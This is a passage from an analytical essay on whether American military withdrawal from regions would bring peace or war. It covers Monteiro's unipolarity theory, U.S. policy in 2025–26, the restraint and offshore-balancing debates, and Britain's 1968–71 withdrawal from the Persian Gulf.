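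Africa is a better illustration. The United States had largely disengaged from the continent by the mid-1990s, but in August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, and the United States then fired missiles at a factory in Sudan. Disengaging from Africa did not protect Americans from attack there while the United States remained dominant in the Middle East, although the attackers were terrorists and not a government.

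The conditions also overlook the unipole's own region, which it cannot leave. Monteiro's account of why dominance causes wars should apply there as much as anywhere else. If a nearby government defies the unipole, arms itself or hosts a rival's forces, the unipole has the same reasons to attack it as before. Yet Monteiro writes that a unipolar structure gives a disengaged unipole no incentives for conflict. By his own reasoning, the United States could still fight in the Caribbean even after a perfect withdrawal from other regions.

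### What the unipole would lose

In his roundtable summary of his 2014 book, Monteiro argues that a unipole weighs two costs when it chooses a strategy. The conflict cost is the fighting that the strategy is likely to involve. The competition cost is the risk that other states will build up enough power to end the unipole's lead. Disengagement has a low conflict cost but a high competition cost.

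A nuclear-armed major power has little need to match the unipole's conventional forces if the unipole upholds the status quo in that power's region and lets its economy grow. Monteiro thinks this is why China had remained a regional military power despite its enormous economy. Once the unipole leaves, the states in the region have to arm against one another, and Monteiro expects their military power to grow relative to that of the United States.

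The unipole can lose relative power in this way even if nobody is arming against it. Suppose it spends 10 on its forces and each of three regional rivals spends 3. If the rivals double their spending because they fear one another, the unipole's lead over each falls from more than three to one to less than two to one.

How much this matters depends on what the rivals buy. Coastal missiles and tank brigades may be useful against a neighbour, but they do not let a state fight a long war on another continent, which is Monteiro's test of a great power. A regional arms race could therefore last for decades without producing a second great power. The outcome would be different if one state won the race. In the roundtable, Beckley argued that Chinese hegemony in Asia would make it easier for China to project power elsewhere.

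If a second great power did emerge, the withdrawing state's peace might not last, because war between great powers would become possible again. The United States would then have exchanged fairly frequent wars against weak states for a small chance of an enormous one. Monteiro does not estimate that chance, and without an estimate no one can tell whether the exchange would be worthwhile.

Taliaferro doubted that the question would ever arise. He thought it extremely unlikely that any president would end every alliance, revoke every guarantee and abandon the network of foreign bases, on which the United States had spent heavily. He thought only a catastrophic economic collapse could cause this. He also noted that Monteiro's conditions are stricter than those of other proposals for doing less abroad, such as offshore balancing and restraint.

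Monteiro agreed that such a withdrawal was hard to foresee, but replied that a theory of how any unipolar system works had to include every strategy open to a unipole, however implausible. He also thought the theory could explain why withdrawal was implausible. American governments stay abroad, he argued, because under current conditions the competition cost of leaving exceeds what they would save by avoiding wars.

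This answer makes the promise of peace almost impossible to test. If no government meets the conditions, no one can observe the result, and a defender of the theory could blame any later war on some base or alliance the unipole had kept. The claim about partial withdrawal is easier to check, because governments often cut their commitments piecemeal.

### American policy since January 2025

The second Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, has spoken more sceptically of foreign commitments than any predecessor since the Cold War. It declared an end to "propping up the entire world order like Atlas" in the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025). It also told dozens of wealthy allies to take primary responsibility for their own regions and announced a "predisposition to non-interventionism", while admitting that a country with so many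 interests could not follow this rigidly.

The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) turned these aims into military priorities, putting the American homeland and the Indo-Pacific first. Allies elsewhere are to defend themselves with "critical but more limited support from American forces", according to a passage DW quoted. *US National Defense Strategy* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, described the plan as a rapid transfer of responsibility for regional security. According to New Geopolitics' *U.S. 2026 National Defense Strategy*, the Pentagon regards Russia as a manageable threat and expects Europeans to take the lead in supporting Ukraine.

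None of this comes close to meeting Monteiro's two conditions. The White House counts the country's alliances among its main assets and writes that it cannot give up on Europe. It promises a stronger presence in the Western Pacific and forces able to stop aggression anywhere along the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. It also promises to prevent other states from dominating the world or, in some cases, a single region. Monteiro calls a strategy with these aims defensive dominance.

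In the Americas the administration is pursuing offensive dominance, because it is trying to change countries' alignments as well as preserve its position. Its "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine, the nineteenth-century warning to European powers to stay out of the hemisphere, would keep outside competitors from stationing forces or owning strategic assets there. The administration intends to make alliances and aid depend on governments reducing those competitors' influence. Africa comes closest to disengagement, since the White House wants no long-term presence or commitments there, but American forces bombed militants in Somalia throughout 2025 and struck others in Nigeria that December.

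### What the United States has withdrawn

American deployments have changed less than American language. *Quiet U.S. pullback in Eastern Europe sparks wider allied worries* (Apps, 2026) reported in July 2026 that several hundred American troops had left Estonia without a public announcement. They had arrived only the previous winter, and Estonia's defence minister could not say whether they would return. At the NATO summit in Ankara that month, alliance officials still spoke of an "ironclad" commitment to mutual assistance.

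Larger cuts remained under discussion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a speech on NATO's future in Brussels on 18 June 2026. In *Misguided and Misunderstood*, Friedman and Graefrath (2026) start from that speech to critique the administration's approach to troops in Europe. A formal review followed in July (Euronews, *US begins review of its military presence in Europe*, 2026).

In September, Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026) relayed an NBC report on plans to remove about a third to a half of the roughly 80,000 US troops there. Congress had set a floor of 76,000 but tied it to funds for a fiscal year that ended on 30 September. The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) reported that by mid-November the likely cut had shrunk to about 5,000 troops, or about 6 percent.

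In Asia the main change concerns South Korea, where about 28,500 American troops help deter the North. Outside the Beltway's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy* quotes a Reuters report that the Pentagon now considers South Korea capable of taking primary responsibility for deterrence, a shift that could lead to troop reductions. The American guarantee to South Korea would remain in place even with fewer troops there.

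The administration has therefore not carried out a withdrawal that could test Monteiro's full prediction, but it has created doubt. Within two months, the expected cut in Europe fell from as many as 40,000 troops to about 5,000. The White House called deterring a conflict over Taiwan a priority in its December strategy, yet the defence strategy published the following month does not mention Taiwan (Toropin and Bonnell, 2026).

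A briefing by EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, reports two criticisms from an expert at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank: the Pentagon ranks threats by importance but implies that it can deal with all of them at once, and it doesn't specify what would happen if allies spent too little. In the example of the disputed territory, this kind of doubt leads a neighbour to gamble. No American guarantee has yet failed because of it, but two years is a short time for a government to decide that it can risk such a war.

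### Where the United States has fought

The same administration has used force often. From March to May 2025 it bombed the Houthis, the movement that controls much of northern Yemen. In June it joined Israel's war against Iran by attacking three nuclear sites, and Iran responded by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar. From September it sank boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, saying they carried drugs. In January 2026 American forces struck Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. At the end of February, the United States and Israel began a much larger air campaign against Iran.

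That campaign came less than three months after the White House had written in its strategy that the Middle East was no longer a "potential source of imminent catastrophe". The White House had also written that the strikes of June 2025 had significantly degraded Iran's nuclear programme, and had listed the security of Israel, the Strait of Hormuz and Gulf energy supplies as interests the United States would always have. A government that plans to do less in a region but keeps all its reasons for fighting there can easily end up at war again.

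These events fit Monteiro's account of dominance well. In 2011/12 he wrote that Iran would probably keep seeking a nuclear capability and that the United States would oppose it, by force if necessary. He counted Venezuela among the few resisting states in the Americas, and neither it nor Iran had a patron willing to fight for it. The attack on Venezuela also supports the doubt about his conditions, because it happened in the one region a disengaged unipole cannot leave.

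The American campaigns are much weaker evidence that a partial withdrawal combines the regional wars it permits with wars fought by the withdrawing power. The United States fought its largest campaigns in the Middle East and the Americas, where it had not withdrawn, so it might have fought them even if it had stayed fully engaged elsewhere. The record does not show that Iran or Venezuela acted differently because Washington was reconsidering its troop presence in Europe. A case would support the claim if a state armed or attacked because of a partial American withdrawal and the United States then went to war against it.

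The memory of Iraq has only partly restrained American governments. The United States has not occupied another large country, but it has relied on aircraft, missiles and brief raids, which make it easier to use force often without casualties like those in Iraq.

India and Pakistan exchanged air and missile strikes for four days in May 2025, Israel and Iran fought for twelve days in June, and Thailand and Cambodia clashed in July. All three conflicts are on the strategy's list of eight in which the White House claims President Trump secured peace. The list also includes Egypt and Ethiopia, which were not at war with each other.

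These clashes should not be counted as results of American withdrawal, because the United States had not recently withdrawn a guarantee from any of the states involved and each pair had been quarrelling for decades. An administration that sends envoys to stop distant wars is also not disengaged. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, by far the largest war in Europe, began in February 2022, when American commitment to NATO was strong. Ukraine had no American guarantee to lose, so a loss of protection cannot explain how that war began, though less American support could affect how it ends.

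### Allied rearmament

The clearest change since January 2025 is in allies' defence spending. At The Hague in June 2025, NATO members pledged to raise their spending to 5 percent of GDP by 2035, with 3.5 percent for core defence and 1.5 percent for related needs such as infrastructure. NATO estimated in August 2025 that every member with armed forces would meet the previous target of 2 percent that year, up from three members in 2014. In March 2025, Germany exempted most defence spending from its constitutional limit on borrowing.

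By the Ankara summit, only the three Baltic states and Poland had reached 5 percent. Apps also described a nine-nation defence bank led by Canada and a $50 billion project by a dozen countries to build long-range missiles, but many of these commitments will take years to deliver. In Asia, South Korea raised its defence budget for 2026 by 7.5 percent. Japan brought its target of 2 percent of GDP forward by two years, to the fiscal year ending in March 2026. Several allies have also begun to debate nuclear weapons more openly.

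American policy is only one cause of this. European spending was already rising after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and rose faster after 2022. The four countries that reached 5 percent first all border Russia or its Kaliningrad exclave, which suggests that fear of Russia mattered at least as much as pressure from Washington.

Allies' defence spending can also affect American troop levels. According to The Straits Times, the Pentagon settled on a smaller troop cut because it approved of the extra spending. If allies can keep American troops by arming themselves, comparing troop levels with defence budgets cannot show which one changed the other. Estonia, however, lost troops even though it had met the spending target.

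European rearmament only partly fits Monteiro's account. He expected states in abandoned regions to arm against their neighbours, and the Europeans are arming against Russia. But they are doing so together, within an alliance that includes the United States, and France and Germany show no sign of preparing to fight each other. A complete American departure would strain that cooperation more than anything has since 2025.

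The White House also wants allies to modernise their forces, which Monteiro counts as a cost. Brooks and colleagues argued that American guarantees discourage allies from modernising and so entrench American military dominance. The administration regards their failure to modernise as free-riding.

The White House puts the American economy at $30 trillion and those of its treaty allies and partners at another $35 trillion. If all of them spent 3.5 percent of GDP on their armed forces, the allies and partners would together spend about $1.2 trillion a year and the United States about $1.05 trillion.

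Dozens of governments would share the allied total, and none alone would come near the American budget. The United States would remain the only great power by Monteiro's test. It would lose influence sooner than rank, because the leverage that Brooks and colleagues attribute to American guarantees depends on allies needing those guarantees. Washington has used that leverage to restrain its partners and to stop them from selling military technology to its rivals. Allies that can defend themselves will find it easier to refuse such demands.

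## Do advocates of restraint and offshore balancing accept the prediction?

Most proposals for a smaller American role come from Monteiro's fellow realists, who disagree about what would happen if American troops left a region. Some accept that wars might follow but argue that preventing them is not worth American lives. Others expect most regions to stay fairly calm.

According to Defense Priorities (2024), a think tank that favours restraint, most advocates of restraint believe that the United States is already very secure, has taken on too many commitments, and should let other countries deal with threats in their own neighbourhoods. Offshore balancing adds a rule for when American forces should go back.

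### Accepting the risk of war

Mearsheimer and Walt (2016), in *The Case for Offshore Balancing*, want the United States to remain the only regional hegemon, meaning a state strong enough to dominate all others in its region. They think three areas outside the Western Hemisphere are worth fighting for: Europe and Northeast Asia, which contain the other great powers and much of the world's industry, and the Persian Gulf, which produced about 30 percent of the world's oil.

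Advocates of offshore balancing would keep no American ground or air forces in a key region unless a state looked able to dominate it. They expect plenty of warning, because building that much power takes many years. If such a state does appear, they want its neighbours to resist it first. Washington could send the neighbours aid and promise to rescue them from conquest, but should avoid large deployments. If the neighbours cannot cope, these advocates want the United States to send enough forces to tip the balance, either before a war, as in Cold War Europe, or after one has begun, as in both world wars, and then to bring the troops home as soon as possible.

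They write that promoting peace, "although desirable, is not among" the strategy's aims. Washington could use diplomacy or economic pressure to discourage a war, but it should not commit troops for that purpose alone. They would end the American military presence in Europe, though they admit that this "could increase the potential for trouble there". In their view, a European war would not threaten vital American interests, because neither Germany nor Russia could dominate the continent.

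Mearsheimer and Walt therefore accept that withdrawal permits wars, at least in Europe. They even find regional rivalry useful, because they want the strongest state in Europe and in Northeast Asia to be "too worried about its neighbors to roam into the Western Hemisphere". On this view, the security competition that Monteiro expects after disengagement would help keep Americans safe but leave the people of those regions in danger. E-International Relations' *The Mearsheimer Logic Underlying Trump's National Security Strategy* (2025) finds similar aims in the White House's strategy of that year.

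Critics say that the United States would be drawn into a large regional war anyway. Mearsheimer and Walt answer that it stayed out of the Russo-Japanese War, the Iran-Iraq War and, up to 2016, the fighting in Ukraine. If the United States must fight another great power, they want it to arrive late and let others bear most of the burden, as it did in both world wars. They treat those wars as successes for their strategy, although some 50 million Europeans died in them, so the strategy can clearly tolerate very large regional wars.

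### Mearsheimer's earlier forecast

In *Back to the Future*, Mearsheimer (1990) imagined Europe after Soviet, American and British forces had left and NATO existed only on paper. He expected it to be much more violent than during the Cold War, though probably less so than between 1900 and 1945. He attributed the long peace since 1945 mainly to the presence of two roughly equal superpowers, each with a large nuclear arsenal. After they withdrew, Germany, France, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps Italy would have to watch one another.

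His forecast was similar to the one he and Walt made later, but his advice was very different. In 1990 he wanted the United States to keep some forces in Europe, and he wanted it and Britain to be able to send more against any state that threatened to start a war. He wrote that the main purpose would be to preserve peace, even when no state was about to dominate the continent. He argued that the United States had a real stake in that peace because a European war might involve large-scale use of nuclear weapons.

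Britain, France and Russia still had nuclear weapons in 2016, but the later article does not explain why that danger no longer gave the United States a reason to prevent a European war. If the 1990 argument was right, accepting a more violent Europe is riskier for Americans than offshore balancers suggest.

The forecast is untested because the Americans stayed, but Mearsheimer still holds a version of it. In *Europe's Bleak Future*, a speech at the European Parliament, Mearsheimer (2025) called the American presence a pacifying force that makes it almost impossible for NATO members to fight each other. He also thinks the European Union depends on the security NATO provides. Yet he sees no compelling strategic reason for a large American force in Europe, because Russia is too weak to dominate the continent and China might come to dominate East Asia. He named six places besides Ukraine where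 Russia and European states might fight, including the Arctic, the Baltic Sea and Moldova.

Mearsheimer reaches much the same conclusion as Monteiro about an American withdrawal from Europe, but he does not accept Monteiro's premise that the world is still unipolar. In his view, China and Russia had become great powers by 2017.

### China and the risk of a second regional hegemon

Mearsheimer and Walt make an exception for Asia. They expected China to become much stronger than its neighbours, which are far apart and would find it hard to act together. The United States would have to coordinate their resistance and might have to add its own forces.

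Mearsheimer and Byun (2026) developed this argument in a talk about their book *The Two-Leviathan Problem*, due in 2027. A great power with strong rivals nearby has few forces to spare for other continents. If China dominated East Asia, it could station troops in a country near the United States, build up a government in that region as an enemy of Washington, or support insurgents. The United States could do the same in Asia. Each would fear the other and have a reason to stir up trouble in the other's region first.

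There have never been two regional hegemons at once, so Mearsheimer and Byun studied states that came close. Imperial Germany sought footholds in the Caribbean and tried to provoke a war between the United States and Mexico. In June 1915 the German ambassador in Washington reported that Germany was probably safe from American attack while the Americans were preoccupied with Mexico. Germany achieved little in the Americas, which Mearsheimer and Byun attribute to its enemies in Europe. The case shows that a state fighting for survival wanted to distract a possible opponent, but it is weaker evidence of what a state would do once it had won and was secure at home.

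A member of the audience objected that two such powers would have every reason to leave each other's regions alone and could punish small violations as they happened. Mearsheimer replied that great powers hardly ever cooperate and that whichever side moved first would gain too much. But the United States and the Soviet Union did bargain over this kind of threat in 1962, though only after a very dangerous crisis. The Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba, and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey.

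Most of their fellow realists are less worried. Byun said that at a January 2024 workshop of 14 specialists, everyone except Mearsheimer and himself thought a second regional hegemon would be at most moderately threatening. He quoted Christopher Layne's warning that American officials have exaggerated this danger many times, and said Layne thinks the fear may be left over from before nuclear weapons. Charles Glaser, another prominent realist, argues that the American homeland would be highly secure whether or not the United States kept its commitments in East Asia, and that those commitments raise the risk of an unnecessary war with China.

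Byun argued that anyone who agrees with Layne and Glaser should be an isolationist, because if even Chinese domination of East Asia could not hurt the United States, smaller disturbances there would matter still less. This conclusion is too strong, since a government might make a small effort to reduce an uncertain danger without being willing to fight a war over it. But the disagreement matters a great deal in practice, because Mearsheimer and Walt would keep American forces in Asia, while Glaser's reasoning supports leaving the region to a very strong China and its worried neighbours.

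### Why some expect the regions to stay calm

Other advocates of restraint draw on defensive realism, a theory that states can often protect themselves without threatening others. In a security dilemma, one state arms for its own safety and frightens its neighbours into arming too. Defensive realists think this danger is much smaller when conquest brings heavy losses, defence is easier than attack, and governments can show their intentions are peaceful.

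Water makes invasion difficult, so Japan is easier to defend than a country with a long land border. Occupied populations resist, which makes conquest difficult even after the invader has defeated the regular army. Nuclear weapons add a small chance of an enormous loss. States can also choose weapons that do little to threaten others. If Japan bought mines and short-range anti-ship missiles, it would be harder to invade but no better able to land an army in China.

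These costs can replace a guarantor. In the earlier example, attacking a state without a guarantor was worth 3, an expected gain of 6 minus a war cost of 3. Changing only one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change after the guarantor leaves | Calculation | Value of attacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 − 3 | +3 |
| Resistance raises the attacker's cost to 7 | 6 − 7 | −1 |
| A 5% chance of nuclear retaliation that would cost the attacker 100 | 6 − 3 − 5 | −2 |

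The argument works best against large attacks. A government seizing an uninhabited island may expect little resistance and almost no chance of nuclear retaliation.

Defensive weapons do not remove the commitment problem either, because they still make an abandoned state harder to coerce. A neighbour that wants only safety can accept this, but one that wants territory has a reason to attack before the weapons arrive. The optimistic forecast therefore depends on what local governments want as well as on the weapons they own.

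Eugene Gholz, Daryl Press and Harvey Sapolsky made one of the best-known cases for leaving in their 1997 article *Come Home, America*, which proposed ending most American security commitments and bringing the forces home. Sapolsky, Friedman and colleagues (2009) again argued for restraint in *Restraining Order*. The United States had taken on the defence of Europe and Asia when its allies were poor and exposed to Soviet expansion. Because those allies had since become prosperous, Sapolsky and colleagues believed they could look after themselves.

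Gholz and Press also argued that even if the regions did not stay calm, preserving the peace there would not be worth the expense. Their 2001 article on how wars affect neutral countries is subtitled *Why It Doesn't Pay to Preserve the Peace*. Brooks and colleagues call the analysis strong but object that it relies heavily on a single world war and that trade, production and finance have changed since then.

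Barry Posen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would cut fewer commitments. In *The Case for Restraint* (2007), an essay in The American Interest, he argued that the United States should be slower to use force, more modest about changing other societies, and more distant from its traditional allies. In his 2014 book *Restraint*, he proposed turning Europe's defence over to the Europeans, reducing the American commitment to Taiwan, and keeping the alliance with Japan while asking the Japanese to do more. Posen expects geography, nationalism and nuclear weapons to make it very hard for any state to dominate Europe or Asia. He would still maintain American command of the sea, air and space, so that forces could return if he were wrong.

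Some advocates add that the American presence causes wars. Wertheim (2026) calls the pursuit of global primacy "an engine for generating security problems" that have little to do with American interests. Mearsheimer and Walt hold Washington largely responsible for several Middle Eastern wars. The 2003 invasion of Iraq supports this view, but the argument does not hold for every region. American troops in Germany have not caused a war between Germany and its neighbours, so withdrawing them would remove no such danger.

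### The case for staying

Brooks and colleagues, who defend deep engagement, argue that American guarantees prevent wars in two ways, both of which would end with a withdrawal. The guarantees deter rivals from attacking, and they give Washington influence over allies that might start a war themselves. Brooks and colleagues cite the political scientist Victor Cha, who found that the United States designed its East Asian alliances after the Second World War partly to control anticommunist partners that might attack their neighbours.

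They also argue that the optimistic forecast depends on a narrow view of what governments want. If states care only about protecting their territory from attack, expensive conquest and strong defences should keep them at peace. But research across several fields suggests that states also seek prestige and status, and that some are competitive even when they are fairly safe. Expecting peace after an American withdrawal therefore means assuming that no leader of a major country will let such aims shape its strategy.

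Few of the regional specialists they surveyed expected European great powers to become military rivals again. The specialists worried more that Europe would be too weak to handle another conflict like the Balkan wars of the 1990s. They were more pessimistic about the Middle East, and even more so about East Asia.

Brooks and colleagues rely on a disputed theory too. Much of their gloomiest forecast comes from offensive realism, which holds that states seek as much power as they can because they can never be sure of one another's intentions. Mearsheimer is its best-known proponent. They argue that the United States should not run a "massive experiment" to find out whether the theory is wrong, though they do not claim that it is certainly right.

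This argument treats the strategy as insurance, so it depends on what the strategy costs and what risks it carries. The same three scholars estimated in a 2013 Belfer Center policy brief, *Why America Should Not Retrench*, that it would need defence spending of roughly 3 percent of GDP, less than half the Cold War average. That might be cheap if money were the only concern, but Glaser objects that the commitments themselves could lead to a war with a nuclear-armed China, and a defence budget does not measure that risk. Caution can therefore support either policy, depending on whether one is more afraid of a war that starts after the Americans leave or of one they join because they stayed.

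Brooks and colleagues also answer readers who accept regional wars. Like Monteiro, they expect regional arms races to reduce the American lead, and they expect rivalry to bring more proxy wars and disrupt trade. And if the United States would have to come back to stop China, it must keep its Asian allies and the expensive forces needed to reach them. In 2012 they therefore thought offshore balancing would mean leaving Iraq and Afghanistan, reducing forces in Europe and shifting attention to Asia, which the Obama administration was already doing.

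### Free-riding and reckless allies

Advocates of restraint reply that guarantees also change allies' behaviour for the worse by encouraging them to free-ride, which means leaving their defence to the United States and spending their own money on other things. Mearsheimer and Walt reported in 2016 that the United States had 46 percent of NATO's combined GDP but accounted for about 75 percent of its military spending. They quoted Posen, who called this "welfare for the rich". Sapolsky and colleagues argue that the United States needs to "do less so others will do more."

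Brooks and colleagues doubt that this is free-riding. Because Washington can refuse to protect a country, it can ask for influence over trade and diplomacy in return, and allies that depend on it have reason to agree. They also found no good evidence that military spending at American levels slows economic growth, or that allies grew richer because the United States protected them. These are good answers to the claim that alliances are ruining the American economy, but they do not show that the allies would stay weak if the Americans left. The rise in European military budgets since 2025 suggests that they would not, although fear of Russia explains part of it.

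Sapolsky and colleagues expect withdrawal to make allies arm, as does Monteiro. They think this will let local states deter aggressors, while he sees it as part of a dangerous competition. The speed of the handover also matters. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites a report that Pentagon officials told Europeans at a meeting to take over most of NATO's conventional defence, from intelligence to missiles, by 2027. A quick handover could leave a gap in which American help was doubtful and the European replacement was not ready. A slow one would leave a smaller gap but put less pressure on the allies to fill it.

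Protection can also make an ally reckless. Suppose a protected state wants territory worth 10 and a war would cost it 3. It would win with probability 0.2 alone and 0.9 with its guarantor's help. If *q* is the chance that the guarantor joins in, attacking is worth

10 × [0.2 × (1 − *q*) + 0.9 × *q*] − 3 = 7*q* − 1.

Without help, the ally loses 1 on average by attacking, but it gains on average once *q* is above one in seven. Even a small chance of rescue could therefore tempt the ally into a war it would not fight alone. Scholars call it entrapment when the guarantor is then pulled into the war against its own interests.

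A guarantor can protect itself from entrapment by promising help only if the ally is attacked. Brooks and colleagues cite a study by TongFi Kim, who found that most alliance treaties contain such safeguards. They say it is nearly impossible to find a clear case of entrapment.

This evidence is more reassuring for the guarantor than for the region, because an ally may overestimate the help it will get. In August 2008 Georgia, a close partner of the United States that had no American security guarantee, shelled the capital of the breakaway region of South Ossetia. Russia invaded, and the United States did not fight. Historians disagree about whether American support encouraged the Georgian government, but if it did, it helped cause a war without drawing the United States into it.

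### Why both sides claim Ukraine

Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, and neither country belonged to NATO. It has not invaded Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania, which were also once part of the Soviet Union but joined the alliance in 2004. Supporters of deep engagement see this as evidence that security guarantees deter attacks. The comparison is imperfect because Ukraine is much larger than the Baltic states and matters more to Russia.

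Mearsheimer draws nearly the opposite lesson. In his 2025 speech, he called the 2022 invasion a preventive war that the West had provoked. He put most of the blame on NATO's declaration in April 2008 that Ukraine would one day become a member, and some on Western efforts to bring it into the European Union and support a pro-Western democracy there. In 2008 William Burns, the American ambassador in Moscow, warned that Ukrainian membership was "the brightest of all redlines for the Russian elite". In December 2021 President Putin demanded a written promise that Ukraine would not join, and Russian negotiators asked for its permanent neutrality the following spring.

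Mearsheimer also estimates that Russia invaded Ukraine with at most 190,000 troops, while Germany used about 1.5 million in 1939 to invade the western half of Poland, a smaller country. He concludes that Putin did not intend to conquer all of Ukraine.

There is good evidence that Russian leaders strongly opposed Ukrainian membership in NATO, but much weaker evidence that they wanted only neutrality. Russian forces advanced on Kyiv in the first days of the war, which is consistent with an attempt to install a friendly regime. That could have given Russia control of Ukraine with fewer troops than occupying the whole country. Russia has since declared four more Ukrainian regions part of its territory. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, joined NATO in 2023 without being invaded, so a longer border with the alliance cannot by itself explain the invasion of Ukraine.

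Both readings may be partly right. The 2008 declaration gave Ukraine no date for membership and no protection in the meantime. If Russian leaders expected Ukraine to be better armed and under a guarantee later, they had a reason to attack before then. This is the same commitment problem, except that a guarantor's expected arrival created it. Actual membership might have deterred Russia even though the distant prospect of it provoked Russia.

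Ukraine is therefore weak evidence of what happens when the United States ends an existing guarantee. In 2016 Mearsheimer and Walt also cited the wars in Ukraine, Georgia and the Balkans to argue that American forces in Europe do not ensure peace. None of those wars was fought between two countries under American protection, so they do not contradict Mearsheimer's later claim that NATO keeps its members from fighting each other.

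### Does the prediction apply to these proposals?

Monteiro counts offshore balancing as a form of defensive dominance, and most plans for restraint would involve much less than the complete withdrawal his prediction assumes. Brooks and colleagues sort the proposals by which guarantees each would end and where each would put the troops. One of their examples is Robert Pape, who would keep the existing guarantees but move the forces offshore.

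| Proposal | Guarantees | Forces abroad | Reasons to fight overseas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pape | Keep them | Move offshore | Defence of existing allies |
| Posen | End some | Reduce in several regions | Defence of remaining allies, or a threat to the balance of power |
| Mearsheimer and Walt | Hand NATO to the Europeans | Leave Europe and most of the Gulf, stay in Asia | A would-be hegemon that local states cannot stop |
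| Gholz, Press and Sapolsky | End most | Bring most home | A few emergencies, chiefly in the Gulf |

Each of these proposals leaves the United States with reasons to fight in other regions, so none would give it the peace that Monteiro predicts for a disengaged unipole. Keeping the ability to return also costs money. Benjamin Friedman and Justin Logan of the Cato Institute estimated in 2011 that ending all alliances and sharply reducing the armed forces would save about $900 billion over ten years. Brooks and colleagues expect offshore balancing to save considerably less.

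The regional part of the prediction can still apply, because a potential attacker cares about whether the Americans would resist its plans. Under Mearsheimer and Walt's rule, that depends on how ambitious the plans are. Seizing a small part of Estonia would bring Russia no closer to dominating Europe, so the United States would have no reason to intervene. If a much stronger Russia tried to conquer the continent, American forces would return. Offshore balancing should therefore make small wars more likely in the places the United States leaves, while still discouraging the largest ones.

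Offshore balancing might encourage misjudgement. A series of small conquests could eventually make a state a regional hegemon, and neither the attacker nor Washington may know in advance which one would prompt the United States to return. Sapolsky and colleagues would decide case by case whether to intervene, asking whether a country has first tried to handle the problem itself, whether the United States has an immediate interest or a special debt to it, and whether American help would improve matters. These questions are sensible, but an attacker would have to guess how a president would answer them.

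Gholz and Press are clearer about the Persian Gulf, where, according to Brooks and colleagues, they named three events that could require a quick return: an invasion across a border, an attempt to close the Strait of Hormuz, and serious unrest in Saudi Arabia. A government that published such a list would reduce the risk of miscalculation, but it would also tell aggressors what they could do without meeting American forces. Many of these details remain unsettled, and a RAND study completed in November 2020 identified unanswered questions about how restraint would work in each region.

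Offshore balancers would come closest to disengaging in Europe, where specialists least expect neighbouring great powers to fight one another. Mearsheimer and Walt could therefore accept everything Monteiro says about how wars start and still expect their policy to cause few of them, because they would keep American forces in East Asia. Glaser argues for ending the American commitments in East Asia. If the United States did so, peace there would depend on whether the sea, nuclear weapons and the difficulty of conquest could replace American guarantees in deterring war.

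## What happened when outside powers left regions in the past?

Since about 1900, Britain and the United States have given up military roles in several regions. Wars followed some of these withdrawals but not others. In each case, it matters what the outside power withdrew, what the local states did next, what else could explain their behaviour, and whether the outside power later came back to fight. Other explanations need particular care because a war that starts years after a withdrawal may have nothing to do with it, and a long peace may only mean that no neighbour wanted to fight.

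### Britain leaves the Persian Gulf

For over a century Britain handled the defence and foreign policy of small Arab states along the southern shore of the Gulf, including Bahrain, Qatar and the seven Trucial States, now the United Arab Emirates. Their ruling families managed domestic affairs. Britain kept only small forces there and relied on bringing in reinforcements quickly.

On 16 January 1968 the prime minister, Harold Wilson, told Parliament that British forces would leave the Gulf by the end of 1971. His reasons were financial, according to the Hansard record of the speech, *Public Expenditure*. The government had recently devalued the pound, and in the same statement Wilson brought back prescription charges and delayed raising the school leaving age. He conceded that the military changes would "involve risks", but said that Britain could still send forces from Europe.

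Iran claimed three small islands near the Strait of Hormuz: Abu Musa, Greater Tunb and Lesser Tunb. Britain held that they belonged to two of the Trucial States, Sharjah and Ras al Khaimah. *Deterring Iran, 1968–71* (Mobley 2003) uses declassified British files to show that Iran pressed its claims harder once it expected Britain to leave. An Iranian frigate anchored off the Tunbs on 12 January 1968, four days before Wilson announced the withdrawal. Britain had already begun telling governments in the region about its decision.

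Britain still had a duty to defend the islands until it left. But it was selling arms to Iran, holding naval exercises with it and flying through its airspace to reach the Far East. The plan it adopted in 1969 was therefore a bluff. If Iranian troops landed on the Tunbs, the Royal Navy would protest but not try to stop them. If they had not yet reached Abu Musa, two helicopters would take up to 32 British soldiers there, with orders to contain any landing party without using force, except to protect themselves or the islanders.

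In February 1971 the shah of Iran said publicly that he would seize the islands if diplomacy failed. Britain then negotiated a deal that let Iran station troops on Abu Musa. Neither Iran nor Sharjah gave way on sovereignty, according to The National, an Emirati newspaper. They would share the oil revenue, and Iran would pay Sharjah £1.5 million a year until the emirate's oil income reached £3 million. Ras al Khaimah made no deal over the Tunbs. On 30 November, just before Britain's treaties expired, Iranian marines occupied all three islands. Seven people died in a clash with the police garrison on Greater Tunb, according to *Reaction to Gulf move*, a newspaper report from that week.

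These events fit the bargaining account of withdrawal well. The shah already wanted the islands, and he acted when British protection was about to end. On Abu Musa, the weaker side gave up part of what it held in exchange for money. On the Tunbs, there was a brief fight but no war. Iran's growing wealth and military strength may also have encouraged the shah, but they do not explain his timing.

Britain also had reasons to let Iran have its way. The shah had already accepted Bahrain's independence. Sir Geoffrey Arthur, a British official, wrote in a report quoted by The National that the shah was threatening to disrupt any union that included Sharjah or Ras al Khaimah until the islands question was settled. According to *Britain’s withdrawal from the gulf*, a Durham University thesis, Britain wanted Iran and Saudi Arabia to fill the gap it was leaving, so it stopped backing the small states'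 territorial claims and pressed them to compromise with both neighbours. Britain gave nearly four years' notice of its withdrawal, which allowed the emirates time to form a federation but also gave Iran a deadline to work towards.

### From the islands to Kuwait

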